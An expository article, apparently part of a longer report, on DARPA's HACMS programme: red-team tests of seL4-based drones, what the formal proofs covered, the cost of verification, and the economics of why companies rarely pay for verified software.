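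The red team tried again to break in from outside and failed again. DARPA then let it start from inside, with root access to the Linux partition, so it could run any program there and change anything in it. That was enough to destroy the camera software, and the researchers wanted to know whether the team could do anything worse.

After six weeks, the red team had not escaped from the partition or disrupted either aircraft, according to Fisher and colleagues. In one test, the hackers attacked the quadcopter from their partition while it was flying. They completely disabled the camera software, but the quadcopter kept flying.

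In a demonstration in April 2017, the Air Team flew two versions of the quadcopter, one of which had a security hole in the virtual machine that contained Linux. (A virtual machine is a program that imitates a whole computer, so that an operating system can run inside it.) In the flawed version, the attackers got into Linux over Wi-Fi, reached memory outside the virtual machine, found the cryptographic keys that identified the ground station and replaced them with their own. The quadcopter then stopped responding to its operator, followed the attackers' commands and landed in what the organisers called hostile territory.

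In the secure version, the attackers looked for the keys and found only blank memory. They then tried a fork bomb, a program that keeps copying itself until the computer can do nothing else. This crashed Linux and cut off their own access. The operator restarted Linux over the secure link, and the camera was working again within seconds.

The helicopter flew with its new mission software on 24 July 2015, about 18 months ahead of plan. Its safety pilot noticed no difference in how it handled, which mattered because engineers had reason to fear that extra layers of protection would make the software too slow for flight.

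### The retrofit in four steps

Boeing could not start from scratch, as Galois nearly had with the quadcopter. DARPA's John Launchbury called Boeing's approach a "seismic security retrofit", comparing it to strengthening an old building against earthquakes. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes the method in four steps, using a simplified version of the helicopter.

**1. The engineers run the existing software, with its copy of Linux, in a single virtual machine on top of seL4.** This only prepares for the next step and adds no security, since an attacker who gets into the virtual machine still controls everything that matters. Even for this step, Boeing had to replace the mission computer's processor, because the old one lacked the features that seL4 needs to run virtual machines.

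**2. The engineers divide the software among several virtual machines**, each in its own compartment, and open only the communication channels that the machines need. Smaller compartments confine an attacker more tightly, but separating the software takes more work and exchanging messages takes more time. Boeing separated the flight-control software from the camera-control software and put the data recorder in its own compartment.

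**3. Rewrite the critical parts.** The engineers take the most important pieces out of Linux and rewrite them to run directly on seL4, so the trusted computing base for those pieces no longer includes millions of lines of Linux code. Boeing rewrote the flight part of the mission software in Ivory. With Galois, it added one component that authenticated the ground station and another that checked what each station was allowed to do, because a station allowed to point the camera might not be allowed to steer. The camera software and the data recorder stayed in Linux.

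In the fourth step, the engineers assess the whole system by working out what an attacker could do after taking over each component. The networking software is ordinary C and may well have bugs, but an attacker who controlled it could only alter or inject messages, which the authentication component would reject. An attacker in the camera's compartment could send false data to the mission software, which therefore has to check what it receives.

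The method depends on the running system having the same compartments as the engineers' diagram. A diagram with a handful of boxes and arrows becomes tens of thousands of seL4 kernel objects and capabilities, and one misplaced capability could open an unintended path. The Sydney group's CAmkES, a framework for building systems on seL4, automates this translation. An engineer describes the components and their connections, and CAmkES generates the code that carries messages and a complete list of the capabilities each component should start with. It also generates a proof, which Isabelle checks, that the listed capabilities allow the connections in the description and no others.

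Boeing's engineers on the project included people from both its defence business and its research laboratory. It is unclear how much help they needed. The Air Team's final report credits "the unstinting support of the technology researchers", whereas Cofer and colleagues, describing the same work a year later, wrote of "some support".

### The flight of February 2017

In Phase 3, Boeing extended the work to the flight computer and gave the helicopter a geofence, software that keeps it inside a set area. If an operator uploads a route that leaves the area, the software rejects it. The software also monitors the helicopter's position and speed in flight and, if the helicopter is about to cross the boundary, makes it circle inside the area.

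The final demonstration, on 9 February 2017, involved two attacks. For the first, the red team prepared a tiny computer that posed as a keyboard when plugged into the data recorder's USB socket and repeatedly typed commands telling the camera to fold away. This simulated a maintenance worker plugging in an infected device. The attack made the camera useless on the helicopter's old software, but on the new software the malicious commands could not get out of the data recorder's compartment.

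Boeing wrote the second attack, which imitated a camera that its supplier had tampered with. The helicopter has a mode in which it circles whatever point the camera is aimed at. The altered camera software reported that the camera was aimed at a mountain just outside the geofence, so that the helicopter would fly towards it. The geofence, a separate component that did not rely on the camera's reports, stopped the helicopter before it crossed the boundary. Isolation alone would not have been enough, because the camera was using a channel that the designers had given it.

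DARPA describes the flight as a repeat of the red team's earlier attempts, made with two test pilots on board whose lives the agency was willing to risk. Rockwell Collins describes a more controlled test, in which the attacks followed a script the organisers had set in advance and the first could at worst disable a camera. The safety pilot could switch off the autonomous system at any time. Boeing left out one new component, which determines whether the helicopter is on the ground, and demonstrated it in a simulator instead, because showing an attack on it near the ground seemed too dangerous even with a pilot aboard. The flight showed that the protections worked in a real aircraft, but the six-week assessments are much better evidence that they were hard to break.

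After the programme's last assessment, the red team reported that the vehicles were "resilient against most forms of attack to a degree rarely seen" even in security-hardened systems already in use. The team also reported finding no memory corruption, arithmetic faults or isolation failures in the formally verified components. Cofer and colleagues, who helped build the software, quote these conclusions.

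### Ground vehicles and a public challenge

A separate team led by HRL, a research laboratory, worked on ground vehicles. Its open vehicle was the GVR-Bot, a small US Army robot, and its military one was a Heavy Equipment Transporter, a large truck that the Army had fitted with a self-driving kit. By April 2017 the team had applied the retrofit method to both vehicles, and both ran on seL4, according to Trustworthy Systems' *Starting 2017 off strong* (2017). Hackers from the company Assured Information Security analysed the truck. DARPA mentions their work but doesn't give the result, so the evidence that HACMS vehicles resist attack comes mainly from the two aircraft.

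DARPA reports that attackers also failed to hack the quadcopter in a "hack the drone" challenge at DEF CON, a large annual hackers' conference. Its one-sentence account omits how many people tried, for how long and under what rules, so the attackers could have been skilled hackers working for days or a few visitors who spent an hour on it.

### What was proved and what was not

The HACMS aircraft contained a mixture of proved, generated and ordinary code, although descriptions of the programme often call its vehicles "formally verified". The table shows the state of the main parts at the end of the programme, according to Rockwell Collins and to Cofer and colleagues.

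| Part | Quadcopter | Little Bird |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel of the mission computer | seL4 for Arm, with a proof that the C code matches its specification | seL4 for Intel, with the proof for the C code unfinished |
| Operating system of the flight computer | eChronos, with a proof about the design of its scheduler and automatic checks of its C code | VxWorks, a commercial system with no proof |
| Flight control code | Ivory | Ivory for the outer part, old C code for the inner part |
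| Handling of ground-station commands | Ivory, with an analysis of the system's design | Ivory, with an analysis of the system's design |
| Networking and device drivers on the mission computer | mostly handwritten C | mostly handwritten C |
| Camera software | ordinary Linux | ordinary Linux |

The first row is the most surprising. The helicopter's mission computer had an Intel processor, and in September 2017, seven months after the final flight, the Sydney group was still working on the part of the Intel proof that extends to the C code. A year later, *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* listed current proofs for only two versions, both for Arm processors. DARPA states that the hackers on the helicopter were "mathematically guaranteed to remain stuck in that partition". They did remain stuck, but no finished proof covered the kernel that confined them. The Intel version shared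 its design and much of its code with the proved one, which is a reason to expect fewer bugs but not a guarantee, as the flaw fixed in 2026 in the kernel for Intel and AMD processors shows.

The proofs came closer to covering the quadcopter's kernel. During the programme, the Sydney group extended its functional correctness proof to the Arm version of seL4 that supports virtual machines, which is the kind of kernel the quadcopter needed to host Linux. But the integrity and confidentiality theorems still do not cover that version.

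Fisher and colleagues write that the Air Team proved memory safety for the quadcopter, but according to Rockwell Collins, a proof that Ivory produces memory-safe C was still "work-in-progress" when the programme ended. Confidence in Ivory came from the language's design and from inspecting and testing its small compiler. Ivory also inserted about 2,500 checks into the quadcopter's code for errors such as division by zero. The team tried to verify some of them automatically, but the program grew too large for the tool. The team hoped to prove in future that none of the checks could fail.

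Code generated by Ivory could still cause memory errors if it didn't match the code around it, as one of Boeing's bugs shows. Ivory generated a function to fill a stretch of memory with zeros, using a length of 300 bytes. Another of the programme's tools had separately generated the description of the same memory, and gave its length as 67 bytes. The function therefore wrote zeros over 233 bytes that belonged to something else, including the address the processor needed to return from the function. This was a buffer overflow, a classic memory error, and both pieces of code had come from tools meant to rule out such mistakes. The program crashed, and the engineers found the fault.

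The tool that gave the wrong length belonged to Trusted Build, a set of programs that assembled each aircraft's final software from a model of its design. Most of Trusted Build had not been proved correct. The proofs about message-passing code in CAmkES covered one of several connection types.

Drivers caused the most trouble. One failed to clear an interrupt, a hardware signal that makes the processor stop and respond, so the signal kept returning until the quadcopter's software missed its deadlines and failed. This happened only under heavy load, and the team fixed it two weeks before the Phase 2 demonstration. Proofs were of little use for drivers because device makers rarely publish an exact description of how their devices behave, and even the informal data sheets contained mistakes.

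Finally, the engineers had to argue from the properties of the parts to those of the whole system. Resolute, one of the two tools they used for this, traced every path through a model of the quadcopter to check that no command could reach the motors without being decrypted. It found the gap when the researchers gave it a model in which a safety controller could bypass decryption. But Resolute works from rules that people write, and one of its example rules treats a program's memory as protected if the model names seL4 as the operating system. A rule like that would accept the helicopter's Intel version of seL4, even though that version was not fully proved.

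The other tool, AGREE, checked how the helicopter's components behaved together over time. For instance, engineers used it to show that the helicopter accepts navigation commands only from a ground station with the authority to navigate. AGREE could not confirm that the helicopter would always accept a new route from such a station, because in the model a second message could overwrite the first before the helicopter read it. The real software prevented this by keeping messages in a queue, which the model had left out. This error was harmless, but other errors in a model could hide real faults. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* acknowledges that the link between the proofs and the security analysis of the whole system "remains informal".

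### How much do the attacks show?

The tests left out several ways of defeating a drone. An enemy can jam its radio, steal an authorised operator's credentials or exploit a hardware fault, and the HACMS software was not meant to prevent any of these. Physical access was also out of scope at first, although Phase 3 partly covered it with an infected USB device and a tampered camera. These limits are reasonable for a programme about software bugs, but an air force choosing a drone has to consider all these threats.

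Within those limits, the red team's failure is evidence that the software is secure, but it isn't proof. Suppose the software has a flaw that a six-week attack would find 30% of the time. The chance that two such attacks both miss it is 0.7 × 0.7, or about one half. The real odds are somewhat worse, because the researchers changed the software between phases, so each version faced fewer attacks than the programme as a whole. DARPA's statement that "the system has yet to be successfully hacked" is undated, and it also means little unless we know how many capable people have tried since 2017, particularly as a research helicopter is a much less tempting target than a phone that a billion people own.

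The programme's strongest reply is that the red team started with root access, which on most computers gives an attacker full control. The hackers could skip the hardest part of a normal attack and spend all their time trying to break out of the compartment, with the source code available to them. The same team had also broken into the original vehicles, getting into a helicopter within an hour. Its failure to defeat the new version in six weeks shows a large difference between the two, even if nobody can say how many flaws remain.

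The tests also checked what the proofs could not, such as the drivers, the build tools and the engineers' reasoning about the whole aircraft. According to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, one purpose of the root-access test was to expose any assumption or faulty connection between components that the researchers had missed. The red team's failure is some of the best evidence available for the security of the vehicles' unproved parts.

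It is much harder to say how much the proofs contributed. Between the first attack and the last, the researchers encrypted and authenticated the radio link, divided the software into compartments, replaced most of the C code, changed the processors and followed the red team's advice. They also used a kernel with proofs or, on the helicopter, a close variant of one. Authentication alone, which doesn't require a proof assistant, would probably have stopped the quadcopter takeover of 2013. The Phase 1 quadcopter resisted six weeks of attack without any isolation between its programs.

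The two quadcopters of April 2017 are the closest thing to a controlled comparison, since both ran Linux in a virtual machine and only one had a flaw in its isolation. They show that an operator can lose the whole aircraft through a single isolation failure, which is a good reason to want a kernel without such failures. But the attackers knew where the flaw was, and the demonstration doesn't show how often a carefully built but unverified kernel would have one, or whether a red team would find it in six weeks.

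DARPA could have tested how much the proofs contributed by building a third quadcopter with the same compartments, authentication and Ivory code, but an ordinary, well-tested microkernel. If the red team had escaped from its compartment on that quadcopter, there would have been strong reason to credit the proofs. If it had failed there too, the case for paying for proofs would have to rest on flaws that six weeks of attack do not find. The difference matters to a government deciding what to fund, because it can buy compartments and authentication without proofs.

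## What did the proofs cost?

Proving seL4's C code correct took about 11 person-years, five times as much work as designing and writing the kernel. The team spent another nine person-years on tools and methods that later projects could reuse. The whole effort cost between $3 million and $6 million, depending on which work one includes and how one prices researchers' time. Every major change to the kernel since then has required more proof work.

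### Where the person-years went

Klein and colleagues broke the work down as follows:

| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 |
| Tools, libraries and methods for proofs | 9 |
| Writing the two specifications | 0.5 |
| Proof from abstract to executable specification | 8 |
| Proof from executable specification to C code | 3 |
| Proof of a faster route for messages | 0.4 |
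| Integrity and confidentiality proofs | 4.1 |
| Checking the compiler's output | 2 |
| A model of how capabilities are distributed, with its proof | 2 |

Published totals differ because they include different work. The figure of 11 person-years covers the two correctness proofs. Fisher and colleagues add two for the kernel and get 13. The often-quoted 20 covers the correctness proofs, specifications and tools, but not the kernel. *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems* (Klein, 2010) gives a total of 25, which includes exploratory work and models the team later abandoned.

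Someone planning a similar proof with today's tools should use 11 person-years as a starting estimate. A government asked to fund the first proof of its kind should expect closer to 25, because a new field has no tools yet and researchers can't know in advance which models they will discard.

All these totals are less precise than they look. The team kept careful weekly records for some later work, including the security proofs, but its figures for the original correctness proof are rough estimates.

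The 7,500 lines took 11 person-years to verify, which is about 680 lines per person-year, or three per working day. At that rate, verifying the 20 million lines of Linux would take 29,000 person-years. The true figure would be higher, because the effort tends to grow faster than the program's length.

### The price of a line

Most published comparisons use dollars per line of code. *Mathematically Verified Software Kernels* (Potts, Bourquin and colleagues, 2014), a white paper by General Dynamics and three of seL4's leaders, puts the cost of verified software at $200 to $400 a line. General Dynamics was building products on this kind of kernel. *Verified software can (and will) be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), a post on Heiser's blog, microkerneldude, compares seL4 with a rival kernel from the company Green Hills.

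| Cost per line | Source | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| $700 | Klein, 2010 | all 25 person-years |
| $350 | Klein, 2010 | 12 person-years on the kernel proof |
| $362 | Klein and colleagues, 2014 | kernel, correctness proof and tools (22.7 person-years) |
| $78 extra | Klein and colleagues, 2014 | integrity and confidentiality proofs |
| $127 | Klein and colleagues, 2014 | forecast for a new kernel and proof using the same methods (8 person-years) |
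| $200–400 | Potts and colleagues, 2014 | the $362 and $78 above, and a forecast that a repeat would cost half as much |
| about $1,000 | Green Hills, as reported by Heiser | design, code, validation, evaluation and certification |

The $362 estimate covers nearly twice as much work as the $350 estimate, so the two must use very different costs per person-year. If both are based on the kernel's full 8,700 lines of C, the assumed cost per person-year is about $245,000 for the $350 estimate and $140,000 for the $362 estimate. The total could therefore be as low as $3 million or as high as $6 million. Even the higher figure is a third of what DARPA spent on the HACMS aircraft.

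The comparison with Green Hills favours seL4 but is loose. Heiser was repeating a competitor's estimate from about ten years earlier, and it included certification, which the seL4 figures leave out. Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics* gives the same $1,000 a line as an industry rule of thumb for the second-highest level of the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products. At that rate, seL4 would have cost $8.7 million. Klein conceded that the comparison was "not entirely fair", since these certificates mostly concern security and involve more than verification, though he argued that verification is the most expensive part. The team's 2009 paper had put the rule of thumb at $10,000 a line, an "embarrassing typo" that the team later corrected.

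Comparing seL4's cost with that of ordinary software is harder still. A standard costing program estimates that a conventional team would need four person-years to write a kernel of this size without any proof. seL4 took 22.7 person-years, between five and six times as many, and the forecast for a repeat is eight, or twice as many. Heiser preferred to compare seL4 with Pistachio, an earlier kernel of the same family that took about six person-years and has no proof. Leaving out the tools, he estimated that seL4 cost two to three times as much. seL4 looks most expensive when compared with its own code, which took only 2.2 person-years to write. But an unproved seL4 would have needed more testing and more repairs later, and nobody has estimated what those would have cost.

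The white paper concluded that "affordability is no longer a barrier to security". Two years later Klein (2016), who co-wrote it, told an audience in *Proof Engineering* that such projects were "still too expensive". The figures fit the second statement better, at least for software whose buyers do not demand high assurance.

### Why did seL4 cost more than CompCert?

Fisher and colleagues compared eight verified systems. Where a project did not report code and proof separately, they gave the sum.

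| System | Lines of code | Lines of proof | Person-years | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 kernel | 10,000 | 480,000 | 13 | 227 cycles per message, against 206 for an unverified kernel |
| CompCert compiler | 42,000 together | | 3 | its output runs 12% slower than GCC's at a common setting |
| FSCQ file system | 24,000 together | | under 5 | 80% of an unverified system's |
| CertiKOS hypervisor | 2,000 | 18,500 | 1 | less than twofold slowdown on most tests |
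| SHA-256/HMAC cryptography | 407 | 14,400 | not reported | equal to an old version of OpenSSL |
| RockSalt sandbox | 100 | 10,000 | under 2 | faster than Google's equivalent |
| Nucleus garbage collector | 6,000 together | | 0.75 | "competitive" |
| Quark web browser | 5,500 together | | 0.5 | 24% overhead |

The first row is misleading because it combines the effort for the 2009 correctness proof with the size of the proof and specification several years later, after the team had added the security theorems and much else. Heiser wrote in another post, *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025), that the 2009 proof had 200,000 lines, 165,000 of them written by hand. With that correction, the seL4 team produced about 13,000 lines of code and proof per person-year, close to the roughly 14,000 that CompCert's developers produced, although the seL4 team had far more to prove.

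Fisher and colleagues suggest two reasons why a kernel is harder to verify than a compiler. A compiler's correctness takes one sentence to state, while a kernel's specification has to describe every operation, and seL4's is 4,900 lines long. A compiler is also modular, unlike a microkernel. CompCert, for example, translates a program in more than ten separate passes, each with its own proof.

The choice of programming language also affected how much work the proofs took. Leroy wrote CompCert inside Rocq, which then generated the running compiler, so he had no handwritten C to verify. The seL4 team used C for its speed and spent three person-years proving the connection between the C code and the executable specification.

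Comparing systems by their ratio of proof to code can also favor those that prove less. Heiser gives the example of a sorting program that is proved only to return a list of the right length in ascending order. A program that returns [0, 1, 2] for every list of three numbers would meet that specification. Requiring every number in the output to come from the input rules that program out, but still allows one that turns [3, 1, 3] into [1, 1, 3]. To rule out both, the proof must show that each number appears as often in the output as in the input. A correct sorting program needs no new code to meet the stronger specifications, but its proof gets longer, so a low ratio may just mean a weak specification. Heiser has an interest in this argument, since seL4 has the highest ratio of the six systems he compares, but the example is sound.

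### How the work grows

The Sydney group also used its records to look for ways to predict the cost of a proof. Staples, Kolanski and colleagues (2013) found that code length is roughly proportional to specification length. Staples, Jeffery and colleagues (2014), in *Productivity for Proof Engineering*, found that effort rises in proportion to the length of the proof. Matichuk, Murray and colleagues (2015), in *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification*, examined 15,018 lemmas, the intermediate results that make up a large proof, and found that the length of a lemma's proof grows with the square of the size of its statement.

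They measured a statement by the number of definitions needed to express it. "Every waiting thread is runnable" requires definitions of "waiting" and "runnable", the definitions that those two rely on, and so on, with each counted once. The length of a proof likewise includes the proofs of all the lemmas it uses from the same project. For the lemmas about seL4's invariants, Matichuk (2018), in *Automation for Proof Engineering*, gives the best-fitting curve as

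*lines of proof = 0.04325x² − 4.399x + 100.4,*

where x is the size of the statement. A statement of size 400 needs about 5,300 lines on this curve, and one of size 800 about 24,300.

The invariants help to explain the square, because every operation has to preserve all of them. With ten operations and ten invariants there are 100 things to check, and with twenty of each there are 400. Dividing a system into independent parts helps for the same reason. If the cost is proportional to S² for a specification of size S, then k separate parts of size S/k cost

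*k × (S/k)² = S²/k,*

so ten parts would cost a tenth as much as one block. Heiser, who makes this calculation, calls it heavily simplified, because the parts need extra specifications where they meet and a further proof that they work together. He doubts that seL4 could be divided in this way at all.

The square law describes past projects but is poor at forecasting new ones. For the confidentiality proofs, the raw count of definitions explained only 15% of the variation in proof length. When Matichuk ignored definitions that a proof never used, the count explained between 69% and 94% of the variation in each of the six projects, but nobody can identify those definitions until the proof is finished. Four of the six projects were parts of seL4. Klein, Andronick and colleagues report in *Provably Trustworthy Systems* that a later study of a public archive of Isabelle proofs found the square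 law in about 50 of 200 articles, and that the best fits were mostly in articles on software. No such formula could work for every theorem, since Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line to state and took mathematicians over 350 years to prove.

A different programming language can reduce the effort of verification. The Sydney group designed Cogent, a language whose compiler produces C code together with a proof that the C is correct. Verifying two functions of a file system, about 500 lines in total, took 0.6 person-years per thousand lines, compared with 1.4 for seL4. A file system is also easier to divide into parts than a kernel, so the language accounts for only part of the reduction. In 2016 Heiser was confident that verified software would cost no more than ordinary software within a few years. By April 2025 he expected that nobody would soon verify anything like seL4 at a significantly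 lower cost, though he wrote this before AI agents were producing millions of lines of proof.

### Repairing proofs

When programmers change a verified kernel, the old theorem no longer applies to the new code. The seL4 team reruns its proofs automatically after each change, and Isabelle identifies the steps that fail, which people then have to repair.

Klein and colleagues found that the effort needed to prove a change depended less on how much code changed than on how many invariants the change affected. A small optimisation that took a day to write took two or three days to prove. A new kernel call that combined several existing ones also took a day to write but about a week to prove. Adding interrupts, page tables and address spaces took several months of programming and 1.5 to 2 person-years of proof.

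One change affected less than 5% of the code, but repairing the proofs took about a person-year, or 17% of the effort spent on them up to that point. The team had introduced reply capabilities, single-use tokens that let a program answer a message it has received. The kernel creates each token during the exchange and deletes it immediately afterwards. Before this change, the kernel had created and deleted capabilities only under carefully controlled conditions, and many invariants relied on this.

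There is some saving on the other side, because programmers rarely have to fix bugs in verified code, despite exceptions like the garbled reply.

The proofs have kept growing with the kernel. They grew from 200,000 lines in 2009 to 480,000 by 2014, including specifications. Part of this growth came from the integrity and confidentiality theorems, but Matichuk's figures suggest that these needed only about 28,000 lines. They needed so few because the team could prove them about the short abstract specification and use the correctness proof to extend them to the code. Integrity took just over seven person-months, a tenth of what the team estimated for a direct proof about the C code. Confidentiality took more than three person-years, nearly half of which went on removing choices that the specification had left open and repairing the correctness proof to match. The rest of the growth included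 the model of capabilities, the faster message route and new kernel features. *The seL4 Verification Journey* (Andronick, 2022) reports that the total had passed a million lines by 2022, as the team extended the proofs to more processors and configurations.

Supporting new hardware has recently become easier. Klein reported in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2025 Abstracts* (2025) that the share of Arm platforms with a verified kernel had risen from 13% to 90% in a year, and that developers had added one new platform without help from proof engineers. The work was part of PROVERS, a DARPA programme that aims to make verification less dependent on experts. Extending existing proofs to more machines is a different problem from repairing them after a change like reply capabilities.

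### The cost in speed

In the 1970s, researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, simplified a version of Unix so that they could verify it, and the simplifications made its kernel about ten times slower. seL4 comes much closer to the speed of unverified kernels. It delivers a short message in 227 processor cycles, while OKL4, an unverified kernel of the same family, takes 206 on the same hardware. The 10% difference is about 40 billionths of a second per message.

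Unverified code is sometimes faster because it lacks checks it needs. In 2009, seL4's fast route for messages took 224 cycles and had no proof. While proving it correct, the team found rare cases that it handled wrongly, and the checks added to fix them raised the time to 259 cycles. Later tuning reduced it to 227. An unproved version reached 188, and Klein and colleagues saw no fundamental obstacle to verifying it. But each further improvement saved less time and still required new proofs.

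Verification has done far more to slow seL4's response to urgent events. Because the kernel mostly runs with interrupts switched off, a signal from a sensor may have to wait for the kernel to finish its current operation. In 2012 the team calculated that this wait could never exceed 481 microseconds on its test board, and the longest wait it observed was 95. It estimated that an unverified seL4 could guarantee a maximum of about 60, close to the 41 it calculated for QNX, a commercial system. To reach 60, the kernel would have to pause for interrupts in many more places, and each pause would need new invariants, most of them hard to prove. The team accepted the longer wait, which it considered tolerable for many but not all real-time systems.

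## Why did software companies not pay for this themselves?

The first proof of seL4 cost between $3 million and $6 million. A large maker of phones or cars could easily have afforded that, but none commissioned such a proof. A company cannot easily keep the benefits of a proof to itself, and its customers seldom pay extra for security they cannot see. Companies did pay for formal verification where failures would have cost them directly, though most bought weaker guarantees than seL4's.

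### A worthwhile proof that nobody buys

Suppose that proving a kernel correct costs $6 million and that fifty companies could use the result. Ten of them make aircraft parts or medical devices, and the proof would save each of these $1.4 million in testing and repairs. The other forty make cheaper gadgets and would save $150,000 each. The total benefit is

*10 × $1.4 million + 40 × $0.15 million = $20 million,*

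more than three times the cost. But a company that paid for the proof alone would lose at least $4.6 million. Write *v* for what the proof is worth to one company and *C* for its cost. The proof is worth having if the sum of all the *v*'s is greater than *C*, but a company acting alone will buy it only if its own *v* is greater than *C*.

If the ten large companies each paid $600,000, each would get $1.4 million in benefits, a net gain of $800,000. But a company that refused to pay would still get the full $1.4 million if the other nine went ahead, so each has a reason to hold out.

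Alternatively, an investor could pay for the proof, keep it private and sell licences. At $1.4 million a licence, ten companies would buy, and the investor would make a profit of $8 million. At $150,000 all fifty would buy, but they would pay only $7.5 million in total, compared with $14 million at the higher price. The proof would therefore get made, but the forty smaller companies would go without it and lose $6 million of benefit, even though sharing it with them would cost nothing.

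If this is the main obstacle, companies will pay only where one of them has enough at stake to cover the whole cost. *The Economics of Information Security* (Anderson and Moore, 2006) describes a model by the economist Hal Varian with the same result. When a system's reliability depends on everyone's combined effort, the party with the most to gain relative to its costs does the work and the others free-ride.

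Methods are even harder to keep private than proofs. Heiser argued in *Giving it away?* (microkerneldude, 2012) that once people know a kernel can be verified, they can figure out how to do it, especially since his team had published the basics. A company that funds the first proof of its kind therefore also helps its competitors, who can save money by waiting.

### Why buyers do not pay more for security

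An investor can sell licences only to customers who believe the proof is worth the price. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), Ross Anderson used the economist George Akerlof's model of the used-car market to explain why they might not. In the model, 100 good cars are worth $3,000 each and 100 "lemons" are worth $1,000 each. Only the sellers know which is which, so buyers offer the average, $2,000. Nobody sells a good car at that price, and once buyers notice, the price falls to $1,000 and only lemons are for sale.

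Buyers of software often cannot tell good products from bad, and Anderson and Moore add that in many cases the vendor doesn't know how secure its own product is either. Verification that works is also hard to notice. *Software is Infrastructure* (Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues, 2025) points out that engineers fix the bugs verification finds before those bugs do any harm, which leaves hardly anything to measure.

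In the example above, suppose many vendors claim that their kernels are secure and buyers believe one such claim in five. Each of the ten large companies would then pay at most 0.2 × $1.4 million = $280,000. Together they would pay at most $2.8 million, less than half the cost of the proof, so the investor would not fund it.

A buyer can rerun a machine-checked proof instead of trusting the vendor, but somebody still has to judge whether the specification and assumptions suit the buyer's product, and few buyers employ anyone who can. The usual substitute is a certificate from an outside laboratory. Anderson distrusted these certificates because, under the Common Criteria, the vendor chooses and pays the laboratory, so it looks for the most lenient one. Website certificates had a similar problem. Anderson and Moore cite a study that found about 3% of websites were malicious, compared with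 8% of those with a certificate from one large provider.

If buyers' ignorance is the main obstacle, companies will verify software they run themselves, since they have no customer to convince. Sellers of verified software will do best with buyers, such as armed forces, that have their own experts.

### Liability, speed and skills

Software makers also have less reason to prevent flaws if somebody else pays for the damage. Anderson's example is fraud at cash machines. American banks had to disprove a customer's claim when a withdrawal was disputed, whereas in Britain the burden of proof was on the customer and was almost impossible to meet. British banks grew careless and suffered much more fraud than American banks, although they spent more on security. Fisher and colleagues note that society has traditionally not held software authors responsible for flaws, and suggest that verification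 could become a very good investment in industries where they were held responsible. We would therefore expect to find verification where makers have to recall faulty products or answer for accidents.

Delay can cost a company more than bugs do. People choose a computing platform partly because others already use it, so an early lead tends to grow. Anderson thought this made the attitude "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" perfectly rational. A platform's owner also has to attract outside developers, and strict security makes the developers' work harder. *Formal Methods* (2020), a guide to industrial practice, argues instead that companies hurry because they do not realise that they will later spend much longer on maintenance than they would have spent improving quality during development.

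This disagreement matters because better information would change what companies do only if they are wrong to hurry. In *Towards making formal methods normal* (2020), Reid, Church and colleagues, most of them at Google, doubted that telling engineers to care more about correctness would help much. They proposed tools that would save programmers at least as much time within a week as they took to use. On either view, companies in fast-moving markets will avoid proofs that take years, but may accept checks that take minutes.

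Finally, few people can write these proofs. Fisher and colleagues cite a 2006 estimate of fewer than 5,000 experts in formal methods worldwide. At the seL4 team's rate, 5,000 experts working on nothing else would verify about 3.4 million lines of code a year, a small fraction of the Linux kernel. *Applying Formal Methods Tools to an Electronic Warfare Codebase* (2026) cites a survey in which experts named engineers' lack of training and academic tools that nobody maintains professionally among the main barriers.

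A shortage of skills becomes a market failure if employers won't train people for fear of losing them to a competitor. Scarcity alone isn't a market failure, since surgeons are scarce too and patients pay for them. While the shortage lasts, only companies that can hire leading experts will attempt full proofs, and part of any extra money for proofs will go to higher salaries.

### The company that owned seL4

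Open Kernel Labs, or OK Labs, a company that NICTA spun off in 2006, had both proved and unproved kernels to sell. Heiser, one of its founders, distinguishes three:

- **L4**, which the company marketed as the OKL4 microkernel, was open source and had no proof. Qualcomm, which makes chips for phones, adopted it for its modems before OK Labs existed.
- **The OKL4 Microvisor** was a new product that OK Labs wrote from scratch, also without a proof. Customers paid a royalty for each device.
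- **seL4** had the proof. NICTA first licensed it exclusively to OK Labs in return for shares, and the company later acquired all the rights.

Trustworthy Systems' archived *L4.Verified* page describes OKL4 as "quite similar to seL4". Heiser estimated in 2012 that OKL4 had reached over 1.5 billion devices. General Dynamics (2012) gave a figure of 1.6 billion that September, when it announced that it had bought OK Labs, and later claimed more than 2 billion. In *OK Labs Story (5)* (microkerneldude, 2014), Heiser wrote that the total for L4 should be well over 3 billion by then. All these figures come from people with a stake in the technology, though Qualcomm's huge sales of phone chips make them plausible.

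OK Labs earned no royalties on the billions of L4 kernels in Qualcomm's chips, because Qualcomm used L4 under its open-source licence and paid for consulting. Heiser believes that Qualcomm would almost certainly not have adopted L4 if it had been proprietary. Qualcomm wanted a fast kernel with memory protection and a way to run Linux in a virtual machine. It later moved its main modem software to an in-house operating system that had no memory protection. Heiser blames office politics and his own company's negotiating style for the switch, but Qualcomm evidently thought it could manage without memory protection, and therefore without proof that the protection worked.

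OK Labs once hoped to sell proofs. LinuxDevices reported that the company planned to ship a "provably bug-free version of OKL4 by 2008", and Eric Brown wrote at Linux Today that it called NICTA's code "OKL4 Verified" after the proof was finished. Heiser writes in microkerneldude's *OK Labs Story (9)* (2014) that when NICTA delivered seL4 in 2010, the chief executive had already decided seL4 was of no use, after a "market validation" exercise in which the company consulted established firms. Heiser thought the exercise absurd because it amounted to asking these firms whether they would like a technology that would disrupt their own business.

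When the owners put OK Labs up for sale, their slides never mentioned seL4. One slide advertised the "World's only fully verified Microvisor", although the Microvisor had no proof. If Heiser's account is right, this is an example of the lemons problem, since only an expert would have known that the proof was for seL4, a different kernel. General Dynamics bought the company in August 2012 for an undisclosed sum, which Heiser says roughly returned the investors' money.

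Weak demand is a better explanation than free riding for why seL4 failed to sell, since companies could not free ride on the finished kernel while it was still proprietary. Heiser presented a market analysis to the board in 2009, which he describes in microkerneldude's *OK Labs Story (8)* (2014). He estimated that software for running virtual machines on phones would bring in at most $100 million a year, shared among many competitors. Most businesses were content with "good-enough" security. He recommended cars and national security instead, and these were the only two fields in which OK Labs had made royalty deals by the time it was sold.

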